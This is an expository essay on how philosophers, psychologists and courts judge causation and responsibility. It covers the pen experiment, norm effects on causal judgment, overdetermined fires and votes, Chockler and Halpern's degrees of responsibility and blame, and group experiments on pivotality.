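All these concepts are defined by what would follow from setting some variables and leaving or freezing others. The philosopher Ned Hall thinks that this is not enough. He distinguishes two forms of causation, dependence and production. In production, a cause brings about its effect through a connected process. Hall could say that the leader and the henchman both produced the death but that the death depended only on the leader.

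Fischer replies with a case in which nobody produces anything. A child is drowning in a storm, and two lifeguards could save the child only by going out together. The chief lifeguard decides it is too dangerous, and the assistant, who always follows the chief, also stays ashore. Hall would have to say that the assistant was not a cause of the drowning, which Fischer finds implausible. Fischer calls the chief a total cause and the assistant a contributing cause, like the leader and the henchman.

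This is a good reason not to rely on production alone, but it doesn't make the concept useless. Fischer concedes that production seems to be what people have in mind in many cases with a backup, and sees no straightforward way to define it as path-changing or contributing causation. The owner of the broken bottle might well mean production when asking whose stone broke it.

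## A professor, an assistant and the missing pens: what ordinary causal judgments are for

Philosophers mostly judge cases like the two stones by their own sense of who caused what, while psychologists ask large numbers of other people. In one of the psychologists' best-known stories, people single somebody out even though the equations give no reason to.

The receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, while faculty members are supposed to buy their own. Both groups take pens, although the receptionist has repeatedly emailed reminders of the rule. One Monday morning, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later that day the receptionist has to write down an important message, but there are no pens left.

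Knobe and Fraser reported the experiment in *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008). Each participant rated one of two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was 5.2 for "Professor Smith caused the problem" and 2.8 for "The administrative assistant caused the problem".

Let P be 1 if the professor takes a pen, A be 1 if the assistant does, and N be 1 if the desk runs out. Then N = P ∧ A. The pens would have lasted if either person had not taken one, so both acts pass the but-for test. Like the single equation for the bottle, this one is symmetric between the two people, so no definition of actual causation can single out the professor from the equation alone. A definition that includes Halpern and Hitchcock's normality requirement can. The professor's act breaks a rule, but it isn't unusual, since faculty members take pens all the time.

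### Changing what is abnormal

A planner who has the equations can already work out what would follow from any change, so it is unclear why people also need a concept of actual causation, especially one that is sensitive to rules about taking pens. Hitchcock and Knobe argue in *Cause and Norm* that the concept is useful because it is selective. Lewis had declined to discuss how people pick out one cause among many, calling it "invidious discrimination". Hitchcock and Knobe reply that a concept that counted every contributing factor equally would add nothing to the equations.

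Their account starts with how people imagine things going differently. A student who fails a test could truthfully say that she would have avoided the F if a lion had eaten the teacher, or if she had drunk less the night before, but only the second thought is useful to her. People tend to imagine something abnormal being replaced by something more normal. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants read about a Mr. Jones who died in a crash on his way home. When the story said he had left work early, they tended to write "if only" he had left at his regular time, and when it said he had taken an unusual route, they tended to wish he had taken his regular one.

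"Abnormal" here means rare, against a moral rule or policy, or not working as designed. Hitchcock and Knobe think people combine these into one judgment of how normal something is. To find the cause of an outcome, people imagine the situation without the abnormal thing, and if the outcome would not have happened, they call that thing the cause. They may never imagine the assistant leaving a pen on the desk, because taking one was normal for the assistant.

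Hitchcock and Knobe argue that it is usually better to change abnormal things than normal ones. If a journal rejects a paper because the reviewer can't stand the word "and", the writer should hope for another reviewer and keep using the word, since few reviewers mind it. If stopping either a bad thing or a good thing would prevent an outcome, it is better to stop the bad one. And it is usually safer to repair a system by returning it to its design. Suppose Lauren's job is to oil a factory's machines, and one breaks down because she forgets. The manager could tell Jane to oil them instead, but then Jane might neglect her own work, and the two would have to keep checking with each other. Knobe had given this story to two groups of 35 people, who rated their agreement from 0 to 6. Agreement averaged 3.34 for "Lauren caused the machine to break down" and 0.37 for the same statement about Jane.

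Hitchcock and Knobe don't claim that people have interventions in mind when they judge causes, or that the judgments always point to the best intervention. In the pen story, stopping the professor may not be the best one. The receptionist's emails to the faculty have achieved nothing, so if she only wants a pen by the telephone, she might do better to ask the assistants to leave her one, or to keep one in a drawer. Hitchcock and Knobe would rather stop the professor because he is doing something wrong and it seems unfair to inconvenience the assistant on his account. But anyone who wanted to blame the professor would give the same reasons, so the pen story doesn't show whether people are looking for something to change or for someone to blame.

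### Where there is nobody to blame

To separate these possibilities, Hitchcock and Knobe gave two more stories to 3,422 people, including 327 who were philosophy professors or had philosophy doctorates. In one, an intern needs two signatures before giving a patient a new drug for kidney problems. The pharmacist checks that the drug is in stock and signs. The attending doctor knows that the drug can have dangerous side effects and that hospital policy forbids this use of it, but signs anyway. The patient recovers without side effects. In the other story, a machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire both touch the battery. The black wire is supposed to touch it, but the red one isn't. One day both wires touch the battery, and the machine short-circuits.

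| Statement (1 = disagree, 7 = agree) | All participants | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor's decision caused the recovery | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| The pharmacist's decision caused the recovery | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| The red wire's touching the battery caused the short circuit | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| The black wire's touching the battery caused the short circuit | 2.7 | 3.5 |

People still favored whatever broke the rule when the outcome was a recovery, which calls for no blame, and when the rule-breaker was a wire, which nobody blames. The hospital result is weaker than it looks, because the doctor's rating of 3.9 is just below the middle of the scale. Participants on the whole did not agree that he caused the recovery; they only disagreed less than they did about the pharmacist. Still, if they disapproved of the doctor and wanted to criticize him, they should have given him less credit for a good result,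 and they gave him more. The machine case is clearer, and shows that rules can affect causal judgments without blame, though blame might have a separate effect when a person breaks the rule.

The psychologist Mark Alicke thinks that people who dislike what someone did want to blame that person, and exaggerate the person's causal role to justify doing so. In an experiment he published in 1992, a driver collides with another car while speeding home to hide either an anniversary present for his parents or a vial of cocaine from them. Participants considered him more of a cause if he was hiding cocaine, although that has nothing to do with driving. Justin Sytsma later found that people also thought the man with the cocaine was a worse driver, which would be a legitimate reason to hold him more responsible for a crash.

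Güver and Kneer (2025), in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, avoided this problem by using rules with no bearing on the harm. In their first story, Mark is smoking at a music festival when Lauren, who runs the stage effects, launches colored powder over the crowd. Neither knows the powder can burn. Mark's cigarette ignites it, injuring several people. In one version no rule applies to Mark. In the others he breaks a ban on smoking, breaks a ban on going topless, or refuses to wear a green cap for a world record attempt. In a second story, sparks from a construction site set fire to trash bags Mark left outside his building. Here the rules forbid leaving things near the entrance, require blue bags, or require a special sailor's knot.

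The table shows how much more strongly people considered Mark a cause in each rule-breaking version than in the version with no rule, measured in standard deviations. Some participants read one version, while others read two side by side.

| Rule that Mark broke | Festival: one version | Festival: side by side | Trash: one version | Trash: side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant (smoking, bags by the entrance) | 1.01 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 0.79 |
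| Irrelevant (going topless, bag color) | 0.63 | 0.09 | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| Silly (green cap, sailor's knot) | 0.45 | about 0 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

A green cap would not have stopped the powder from catching fire. Hitchcock and Knobe's account therefore has trouble with the last two rows, where the injuries would still have happened if Mark had obeyed the rule. A defender could suggest that a man at a concert in his underwear draws attention to everything about him, including his cigarette. That might explain the ratings, but it would also make them a bad guide to preventing fires.

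Alicke's explanation fits these rows better. It also fits the finding that the effect mostly vanished when people could see that the silly or irrelevant rule was the only difference. More than 70% of participants then gave the two men identical causal ratings. But most people still treated the smoking ban and the rule about entrances as relevant when they saw both versions. Güver and Kneer acknowledge that this challenges the bias view. They suggest that some biases survive reflection, just as a visual illusion persists after one has measured the lines, but it is at least as plausible that people think relevant rules matter.

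They also found that blame ratings statistically accounted for the whole effect of each rule on causal ratings. This is weaker support for Alicke than it may seem. Participants gave both ratings after reading the same story, so the analysis can't establish which judgment influenced the other.

### Answering a different question

Samland and Waldmann think that people may reason correctly about causes, and that the problem is an ambiguous question. "Did Mark cause the accident?" can be about what happened or about whether to hold Mark accountable. Breaking a rule matters to accountability, so people who take the question the second way will name the rule-breaker, even if they have no odd beliefs about how accidents happen.

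If this is right, the effect should disappear when the experimenter makes clear that the question is about the mechanism. *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions* reports an experiment in which participants learned the causal facts trial by trial instead of just reading a story. Norms did not influence their causal judgments. Samland and Waldmann predicted this, but learning from trials also gives people repeated evidence of what each factor does, which may have made the rule seem less important.

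A finding by Kirfel and Phillips, which Güver and Kneer discuss, also fits the accountability reading. People don't judge someone who unknowingly breaks a rule to be more of a cause than someone who follows it. Accountability would explain this, since we usually excuse someone who couldn't have known about a rule. Kirfel and Phillips prefer an explanation closer to Hitchcock and Knobe's, in which people don't see an innocent mistake as abnormal and so don't imagine the person acting differently.

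The wires are harder for Samland and Waldmann to explain, since nobody holds a wire accountable. They could treat the machine as a separate phenomenon and say that people notice misplaced parts for ordinary counterfactual reasons, while moral rules affect judgments through the second meaning of "cause". Their view can also accommodate the green cap, because it doesn't require people to be sensible about accountability. It is therefore hard to refute by collecting more ratings of this kind.

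### Explaining to someone who is about to act

None of the experiments so far asked people to choose an action. If causal judgments help people choose interventions, changing which intervention would work best should change what people cite as the cause.

Kirfel, Harding and colleagues, in *Do as I explain*, tested this with 590 people playing an imaginary game show. A blue switch comes on 80% of the time and an orange switch 20% of the time. In one version of the game, the team's score changes only if both switches are on, and in the other, one is enough. For some players the change is a point gained, and for others it is a point lost.

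Each player first chose which switch to change in a trial round. Then both switches came on, and a teammate who didn't know the probabilities asked why they had won or lost the point. The player could cite the blue switch, cite the orange one, or say that both explanations were equally good. The teammate was about to change one of the switches, so the answer would also serve as advice.

Suppose the team wins a point only if both switches are on, and the teammate can turn one on for certain. If the teammate turns on orange, the team has an 80% chance of a point, because blue comes on 80% of the time. Turning on blue gives only a 20% chance. The player should therefore point to orange, the switch that rarely comes on. This matches earlier experiments, in which people tended to cite the abnormal cause when both causes were needed and the normal cause when either was enough.

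But the best advice depends on the goal and on what the teammate can do. The next table shows the team's chance of success when both switches are needed to change the score. Success means winning a point in one column and avoiding a loss in the other.

| What the teammate can do to one switch | Goal: win a point | Goal: avoid losing a point |
|---|---|---|
| Set it for certain | Orange 0.80, blue 0.20 | Orange 1, blue 1 |
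| Shift its probability by 20 points | Orange 0.32, blue 0.20 | Orange 1, blue 0.88 |
| Set its probability to 90% (to win) or 10% (to avoid losing) | Orange 0.72, blue 0.18 | Orange 0.92, blue 0.98 |

In the bottom right cell, the common switch is the better target, even though the equation and the probabilities are the same in every cell. A theory on which people always cite the abnormal cause when both causes are needed would not account for this.

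Kirfel and colleagues assume that people trade off two goals when explaining. The probability of giving an explanation is proportional to

exp(β × (λ × relevance + (1 − λ) × accuracy))

where relevance is how well the teammate would do after acting on the explanation, λ is the weight given to relevance, and β is how reliably people choose the best answer. Both switches really did contribute, so "equally good" gets an accuracy of 1 and naming a single switch gets 0.

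People's choices of which switch to change correlated at 0.87 with a model based on expected reward. Their explanations correlated at 0.81 with a model combining relevance and accuracy, against 0.61 for relevance alone and 0.47 for accuracy alone. The combined model's fitted λ was 0.84, which gave relevance most of the weight. But people chose "equally good" more often when explaining than when acting. For example, when either switch was enough to lose a point and the teammate could cut one switch's probability to 10%, players changed the blue switch when acting, but the most common explanation was that both were equally good.

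This is the most direct evidence here that people adapt causal explanations to what the listener can do. But the design favored this result, because players had just picked a switch for themselves, which may have suggested an answer, and the person asking was visibly about to act. An inquiry after a flood might not produce the same pattern. Kirfel and colleagues also propose that people blame those whose behavior needs to change, which would make blame another useful intervention. This is close to Schlick's view of punishment, and a game about switches can't test it. Moore would say that Suzy deserves more blame than Billy even if both need to change equally.

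Causal judgments could also help the person who makes them. Morris and colleagues suggested in 2018 that people learn how well something works in general by judging, case by case, whether it was the cause and keeping a sort of running tally. *Looking back to plan ahead* develops this idea into a formal account. For example, if someone judges that a product sold because of a viral advertisement more than a celebrity's endorsement, they gain evidence about how to sell the next product.

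The switches also illustrate this when both are needed for a point. When orange is on, it makes the difference if blue is also on, which is 80% of the time. When blue is on, it makes the difference only 20% of the time. Someone who kept count of these judgments would get the figures in the top left cell of the table without knowing the switches' probabilities. The proportion would also be higher for the rare factor with a common partner, which people likewise judge to be more of a cause.

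On this account, actual causation helps people choose actions by providing evidence about influence. It might even help in cases of preemption. Knowing that Assassin's poison killed the victim doesn't help anyone save that victim, but it suggests that poison would kill someone whom no Backup was waiting to poison. Causal judgments that depended on a silly rule would be poor evidence, since counting the fires caused by a man without a green cap doesn't teach anyone how to prevent fires.

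### One word or two concepts

The pen experiment offered people only the word "caused". Beller and Gerstenberg (2025), in *Causation, Meaning, and Communication*, studied how people choose between "caused", "enabled", "affected" and "made no difference". In their model, a speaker imagines how events could have gone and works out how the candidate cause mattered. Linglib, a library of formalized linguistic theories, lists three ways it can matter: it may influence whether the outcome occurred, influence how it occurred, or be sufficient for it. Each expression requires a different combination of these. "Caused" is the most specific, followed by "enabled" and then "affected", so whatever caused an outcome also affected it.

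Speakers then choose the most informative expression that is true. If someone says that a ball "affected" the outcome, a listener can infer that "caused" would have been too strong. Beller and Gerstenberg tested the model on moving physical scenes, asking participants both to choose expressions and to interpret them. The model fitted better than a version without reasoning about the alternatives.

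So the assistant's rating of 2.8 doesn't show that people think the assistant contributed nothing. They may have thought a weaker word would be fairer. English also has stronger words, such as "kill". Beller and Gerstenberg retell an example from the linguist Jerrold Katz in which a gunsmith repairs a sheriff's gun badly, it fails to fire in a duel, and an outlaw shoots the sheriff dead. The gunsmith caused the sheriff to die, but only the outlaw killed him.

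These words do not match the distinction between influence and actual causation. In the physical scenes, speakers use "affected" to make a weaker claim about an event that has already happened, whereas Gallow's "influence" is a relation between how one thing is set and how another turns out. A speaker could use every expression on the scale and still need the concept of influence to choose an action.

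The ratings, 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant, are also consistent with four different accounts of the concept or concepts behind "cause". Samland and Waldmann say the word has two meanings, one of them about accountability. Sytsma thinks it has a single ordinary meaning that is partly about responsibility, so people who name the professor are using it correctly. Alicke thinks its meaning is purely descriptive and people misapply it. Hitchcock and Knobe think people have one concept and consider what is abnormal when they apply it. *Cause and Burn* describes a further disagreement, over whether the everyday notion of a cause is one of production or of dependence. The pen case doesn't settle that either, since both people helped to empty the desk and the shortage depended on both.

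An average can also combine groups of people who judge differently. When participants saw the festival with and without the smoking ban, about a third gave the two men the same causal rating and the rest gave them different ratings. The two groups may have understood "caused" differently, or they may have agreed about its meaning but disagreed about whether smoking bans matter.

People's actions are better evidence about whether they have a separate concept of influence. The game-show players mostly chose the right switch before anyone asked them about causes, and some then did not single out that switch when explaining what had happened. A sharper test would give the same people a story in which the person most at fault is the hardest to stop, and ask them whom to stop, whom to blame and who caused the harm. In the receptionist's office, the story could involve a professor who ignores every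 email and an assistant who would gladly leave the last pen if asked.

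## Two fires and an 11–0 vote: outcomes with more causes than they needed

In the receptionist's office, the pens ran out only because two people each took one. Other outcomes have more causes than they need. Suppose two campers, acting separately, carelessly start fires on opposite sides of a wood. The fires merge and burn down a house, though either would have burned it down alone. Philosophers call this symmetric overdetermination, where two or more events together bring about an outcome although fewer would have been enough.

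Let F be 1 if the first fire starts, G be 1 if the second fire starts, and H be 1 if the house burns. Then H = F or G. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) uses the same equation for a forest fire with two sources, lightning and an arsonist's match. A firefighter can see from the equation that saving the house requires putting out both fires. The equation is less helpful to a court deciding whether the campers must pay.

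Under the but-for test, neither camper would be responsible, because either fire alone would have burned the house. The owner would get no compensation, but would have received it if only one camper had been careless.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains why the test is popular all the same. People care whether a defendant made a difference to how things turned out, both when they explain a harm and when they blame someone for it. But courts in the English-speaking world don't follow the test consistently when a harm had two sufficient causes:

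| The other sufficient cause | Defendant did something | Defendant failed to do something, despite a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody else's wrong | Liable | Usually not liable |
| A natural event or condition | Almost always liable | Not liable |

So both campers would have to pay, and so would a single camper whose fire merged with one that lightning had started.

### A necessary part of a sufficient set

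The American legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a different test: a condition was a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. One such set contains the first fire, the dry timber and the wind, but not the second fire. This set is enough to burn the house down, but the timber and the wind alone are not, so the first fire was a cause. By the same reasoning, the second fire was also a cause.

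*Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (Hiller and Heitzig, 2021) illustrates the test with five people who push a car off a cliff when three could have done it. The car would still have gone over if any one of them had not pushed, but each is a necessary member of some group of three.

Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, trace the idea to John Stuart Mill, who thought that an effect usually follows from a set of conditions rather than a single one. They regard the but-for test as a special case that works only when there is no overdetermination. If only one set of conditions was sufficient for the outcome, any condition necessary for that set to be sufficient was also necessary for the outcome.

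The new test must still exclude backups. *Causation in (Criminal) Law* (Simester 2017) discusses an English case from 1910 in which a man named White poisoned his mother's milk. She drank it but died of an unrelated heart attack before the poison could work. White did not kill her, though the poison might seem to belong to a sufficient set. To exclude it, we must say that a set sufficient for death by poisoning includes the poison taking effect, which never happened. Anyone who applies the test therefore has to know which processes finished, just as the owner of the bottle had to know whose stone hit it.

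Halpern objects that when tests are worded in ordinary English, it is often unclear what counts as a sufficient condition. But Halpern's formal definitions also give different results for the fires. On the 2005 definition, each fire is a cause. On the modified definition, only the two fires together are a cause, and neither is a cause by itself, just as the henchman's shot was not.

Suppose eight members of a firing squad shoot a prisoner, and each bullet would have been deadly on its own. In the terms of *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference*, all eight contributed to the death, but none made a difference to whether the prisoner died. A judge who wants to hold all eight responsible needs the idea of contribution, while a member wondering whether refusing to fire would save the prisoner needs the idea of making a difference.

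### The boy on the bridge

A court can need both ideas in the same lawsuit, because proving that the defendant caused a harm doesn't show how much the defendant owes. In Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric Co., which New Hampshire's Supreme Court decided in 1932, a fourteen-year-old boy lost his balance on a bridge. He grabbed one of the company's electric wires to save himself, and the shock killed him. Without the current, he would probably have fallen.

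The current killed the boy, not the fall, just as Assassin's poison killed the victim, not Backup's. But the court also considered what would have happened without the current. If the boy would have fallen to his death, his life had no remaining value to compensate, and the company could owe money only for any suffering from the shock. If he would have survived with serious injuries, the company owed the value of an injured boy's life.

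Suppose, with invented figures, his future earnings would have been worth $30,000 if he had been healthy and $10,000 if the fall had crippled him. Then the company would owe $10,000 for lost earnings if the fall would have crippled him, and nothing if it would have killed him. To work this out, the court has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, just as someone choosing an act compares its consequences with those of the alternatives.

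Wright and Puppe describe a general "no worse off" limit of this kind. It applies when the defendant caused the injury, but it would almost certainly have happened anyway through something for which nobody was legally responsible. They think lawyers often confuse this limit with the but-for test. The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of American law, encouraged such confusions for 75 years by using "legal causation" to cover both whether an act contributed to a harm and how far responsibility should extend. Its latest summary calls the first "factual causation" and the second "scope of liability".

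The limit does not help the campers, since each can point only to another person's carelessness. It might help a camper whose fire merged with a natural one, although, according to the encyclopedia, courts almost always impose liability in such cases. So the two notions are easier to separate in theory than in the decided cases. Even in Dillon, the New Hampshire court said that without damage the company would not be liable at all, rather than liable but owing nothing, because damage is part of what makes negligence a legal wrong.

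### Degrees of responsibility

Voting often produces overdetermined outcomes. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote was necessary, but each vote passes Wright's test because it belongs to some group of six that was just enough to win. Still, it seems odd to hold each of these voters as responsible for the victory as each voter in a 6–5 majority.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore replace the yes-or-no question with a number. If someone's act was an actual cause of an outcome, its degree of responsibility is

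1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. If the act was not a cause, the degree is 0. At 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before a given vote was decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. At 6–5, every winning vote is already decisive.

| Result | Others who must switch (k) | Degree for each winning voter | Sum over the winning voters |
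|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 1.83 |
| 9–2 | 3 | 1/4 | 2.25 |
| 7–4 | 1 | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The campers get 1/2 each, and the five people who pushed the car get 1/3 each. As the last column shows, the degrees are not shares of a fixed total, so a court could not use them directly to divide a bill. They also do not reflect how much each person contributed physically. Simester imagines two attackers who wound a victim, one seriously and the other less so, and the victim dies from the combined blood loss. If the victim would have survived either wound alone, both attackers have a degree of 1. Simester thinks the law of civil wrongs might reasonably charge them different amounts, but that this is a decision about liability, not causation.

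The degree of responsibility can also depend on details of the model. When Suzy's stone reaches the bottle first, Billy's misses. If we may imagine that she doesn't throw and his stone still misses, the shattering depends on her throw without any other change, and her degree is 1. But Billy's aim was perfect, and Chockler and Halpern suggest that it may be unreasonable to imagine his stone missing an intact bottle. If we rule this out, we have to imagine instead that he doesn't throw. That is one change, so her degree falls to 1/2, although only her stone hit the bottle.

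All these figures assume that we know the facts. For someone who acted without knowing them, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what the person believed beforehand:

blame = Σ P(s) × (degree of responsibility in s)

The sum runs over the situations s that the person considered possible. In their example, Suzy throws while considering four situations equally likely: the bottle is already broken, her stone and Billy's will hit it together, hers will hit first, or Billy hasn't thrown. Her degrees of responsibility in these situations would be 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, so her degree of blame is the average, 5/8.

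A person can have some degree of blame for an outcome but no responsibility for it, or the reverse. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one of their rifles has a live bullet but not which one. The marksman who fired it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. A doctor whose drug kills a patient with high blood pressure bears no blame relative to what the doctor believed, if the doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous. The blame may be high relative to what the doctor should have known, and a lawyer could argue that this is the right standard.

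Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, and acknowledge that moral judgments need both.

### Whether a voter should use the same number

Suppose an eleven-member committee is voting on whether to close a clinic. One member values the closure at −600, but voting for it would please the chair, which she values at 50. She is certain that the other ten will vote yes. By the causal formula, voting yes is worth −600 + 50 = −550 and voting no is worth −600, so she should vote yes.

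She would decide differently if she weighted the loss by her degree of responsibility. Voting yes would then count as a loss of a sixth of 600 and a gain of 50, for a total of −50, while voting no would be worth 0. But the clinic will close anyway, so voting no would give up the 50 without keeping it open. The formula that used P(A causes O) makes the same mistake when it implies that Suzy should throw at a window that was going to break. Using degrees of responsibility reduces the mistake but doesn't remove it.

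If she doesn't know how the others will vote, the two numbers still differ. Suppose she thinks that each of the other ten is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the rest. Her vote decides the result only if they split 5–5, which has a probability of 252/1,024, or about 0.25. Her expected degree of responsibility for the closure if she votes yes also includes the cases where the measure passes with votes to spare:

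(252 × 1 + 210 × 1/2 + 120 × 1/3 + 45 × 1/4 + 10 × 1/5 + 1 × 1/6) / 1,024 ≈ 0.40

Voting yes therefore adds about 148 to the expected harm, but she would count about 240 if she used the blame figure instead. If pleasing the chair were worth 200 to her, she should vote yes using the expected harm and no using the blame figure. Blame can never be lower than the chance that her vote is decisive, because it counts every case in which her vote is decisive and then adds something for the other cases.

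If she minds having helped to close the clinic, that should count in how she values the outcome, as Suzy's wish to break the window herself does. Her degree of responsibility might help her decide how much to mind.

### Eight people and eight mice

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested whether people behave worse when they don't expect their own choice to matter. Of their 252 participants, 124 decided alone. Each could take €10 and have the experimenters gas a healthy young mouse, or take nothing and let it live for about two more years. The participants had watched a video of the gassing process. They learned only after deciding that the mice were left over from laboratory breeding and would all have died without the experiment.

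The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without communicating. Each could again take €10 or nothing, but if any member took the money, all eight of the group's mice would die. A member's refusal could save the mice only if the other seven also refused.

Of those who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups (p = 0.04), even though a pivotal group member could have saved eight mice instead of one. Every group had at least one member who took the money, so all the mice in the group condition died.

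Falk and colleagues explain the difference with a formula much like the causal decision theorist's. Let the €10 be worth 1 to a participant, let c be how bad she considers the deaths of eight mice, and let p be her probability that all seven others will refuse:

- U(refuse) = −(1 − p) × c
- U(take the money) = 1 − c

Taking the money is at least as good as refusing it whenever c is no more than 1/p. If she is sure she is pivotal, she should take it only if the mice matter to her no more than €10. If p is 0.05, she should take it even if they matter as much as €200. Group members who thought they were less likely to be pivotal took the money more often (a correlation of −0.54), as the formula predicts.

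The correlation has a weakness, because participants stated their beliefs after choosing, and those who had just taken the money had a motive to say that the mice were doomed anyway. In a second experiment, Falk and colleagues asked uninvolved people to predict the results, and their beliefs were similar to the participants', which makes self-deception a less likely explanation. That experiment replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer, and people were again more selfish in groups. When group members chose in turn, hardly anyone gave up the money after learning that an earlier member had taken it.

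If anything, the participants overestimated their influence. When 58.6% of people take the money, the chance that seven others all refuse is about 0.2%, but three-quarters of group members put it above 3.5%. Falk and colleagues also estimate that about 14% of people would refuse whatever the odds. By the formula, these people gave up €10 for almost no chance of changing the outcome, yet a group made up only of such people would have saved its mice.

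Someone who isn't pivotal may have a reason to take the money but not much of an excuse. If five members of a group took it, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/5 for the deaths of all eight mice, although none of the five could have prevented the deaths alone. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the former finance chief of the fraudulent energy company Enron, who said that the company would have found someone else if he had refused to go along, but that this didn't excuse him.

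### Who gets punished after a vote

Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2014), in *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting*, studied how people assign responsibility for a vote that leaves them worse off. Their 144 participants formed groups of six. Three members voted publicly, one after another, on how to divide 30 points among the group. An equal split gave everyone 5 points, and an unequal one gave the voters 9 each and the other three 1 each. One of the three nonvoters could then spend a point to take up to 7 points from the voters. All the nonvoters said in advance what they would do after every possible sequence of votes.

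The table compares these punishments with Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, calculated from the majority rule alone. U is a vote for the unequal split, and E is a vote for the equal one.

| Votes in order | Degrees of responsibility | Average points taken |
|---|---|---|
| U, U, U | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1.50, 1.85, 0.86 |
| U, U, E | 1, 1, 0 | 1.86, 1.92, 0.26 |
| U, E, U | 1, 0, 1 | 1.68, 0.07, 2.39 |
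| E, U, U | 0, 1, 1 | 0.11, 1.83, 2.33 |

People who voted for the unequal split lost 1.40 points on average when the vote was unanimous and about 2.00 when it was 2–1. This fits the idea that surplus votes dilute responsibility. But the nonvoters also considered the order of the votes, which does not affect the degrees. In the first row, they were most lenient toward the third voter, who voted after the first two had settled the result.

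Bartling and colleagues call only the voter who completes the majority pivotal. The word usually covers any voter who could have changed the result, which after U, E, U includes the first voter as well as the third. Across the four sequences, the voter who completed the majority lost 2.12 points on average, compared with 1.72 for others who voted for the unequal split while the result was still open.

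That difference may not be reliable. *An Experimental Study on Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2023 Hamburg thesis, failed to replicate it and found that people punished unkind votes whether or not they were decisive. Even in the original experiment, a first voter who chose the unequal split lost 1.33 points when the other two outvoted her and everyone got an equal share. She had caused no inequality, so the nonvoters must have been punishing her for trying to cause it.

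Some voters seem to have expected the decisive vote to attract more blame. Of those who chose the unequal split when their vote was decisive, about a fifth voted differently when they could leave the decision to a later voter. Their choices depended partly on who would bring about the result.

### Two unpressed buttons

In the cases so far, everyone responsible for the outcome was at least arguably a cause of it. Sartorio (2003), in *The Causal and the Moral*, argues that a person can be responsible for an outcome without having caused it.

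A chemical is leaking at a plant, and the plant will explode unless two workers in separate rooms press their buttons at the same moment. They can't contact each other, but both know what they are supposed to do. Each decides to keep reading a magazine, and the plant explodes. In a second version, a machine replaces one of the workers, but its button jams.

Sartorio argues in three steps:

1. Each worker in the first version is responsible for the explosion. If not, each would escape responsibility because the other had also behaved badly, and two wrongs would cancel out.
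2. In the second version, the worker's failure to press the button did not cause the explosion, since pressing it would have achieved nothing.
3. Whether a person or a machine failed to press the other button can't affect what the first worker caused. So the worker's failure was not a cause in the first version either.

So the workers in the first version are responsible for an explosion that neither of them caused. Sartorio thinks the cause was their joint failure to press both buttons, and that each of them is responsible for the explosion through that failure.

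The second step is open to question. Let A be 1 if someone or something presses the first button, B be 1 if someone or something presses the second, and E be 1 if the plant explodes. Then E = not A or not B, which has the same form as the equation for the two fires. In both versions, each failure to press a button was a necessary element of a sufficient set, so it was a cause by Wright's test. Sartorio anticipates this result from theories based on sufficiency, and replies that such theories would make omissions causes almost everywhere. If a child drowns in water full of sharks that would have stopped any rescuer, a bystander's staying ashore would be a cause of the death. If only a very fast boat could have saved the child, a local manufacturer's failure to supply an engine would be a cause too, even if nobody had supplied the wood or steel either.

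A defender of Wright's test can accept that these are causes and explain differently why calling them causes seems wrong. Under the "no worse off" limit, someone who contributed to a harm may escape responsibility if the harm would have happened anyway through something for which nobody was responsible. Nobody is responsible for a jammed button or a group of sharks, but workers are responsible for their own laziness. So the lone worker escapes responsibility and the two magazine readers don't. This is the moral difference Sartorio wanted, and everyone who is responsible is still a cause.

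This reply seems at least as good as Sartorio's own solution, though it implies a very long list of causes. Halpern's modified definition is closer to Sartorio's solution, since it counts only the two failures together as a cause. The law does not clearly support either side. Courts usually let both defendants off when each failed to act and either failure was enough for the harm, so the magazine readers might escape liability even if they are morally responsible.

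### Responsibility for the climate

Climate change has far more causes than two fires or eleven votes, and people disagree about who is to blame for past warming and who must now act. Hiller and Heitzig note that people commonly measure a country's blame by its total past emissions, while some proposals base its duty to act on its population or economic output. They want measures that also work in other settings and that account for uncertainty and tipping points, such as the loss of an ice sheet, where a little more warming does disproportionate damage.

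They represent a situation as a tree of choices and chance events, and try four pairs of definitions, each with one definition for backward-looking responsibility and one for forward-looking responsibility. In the third pair, backward-looking responsibility measures the risk a person took. It is the amount by which their choice could have raised the lowest probability of harm they could still achieve, in the worst scenario they could not rule out. Forward-looking responsibility measures how much the person's choices could change the probability of harm in the scenario where those choices matter most.

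Hiller and Heitzig deliberately leave the probabilities of what other people will do out of these definitions, because members of a firing squad could otherwise excuse themselves by saying that somebody else was bound to shoot. The participants who took €10 because they expected others to take it could not use that excuse under these definitions either.

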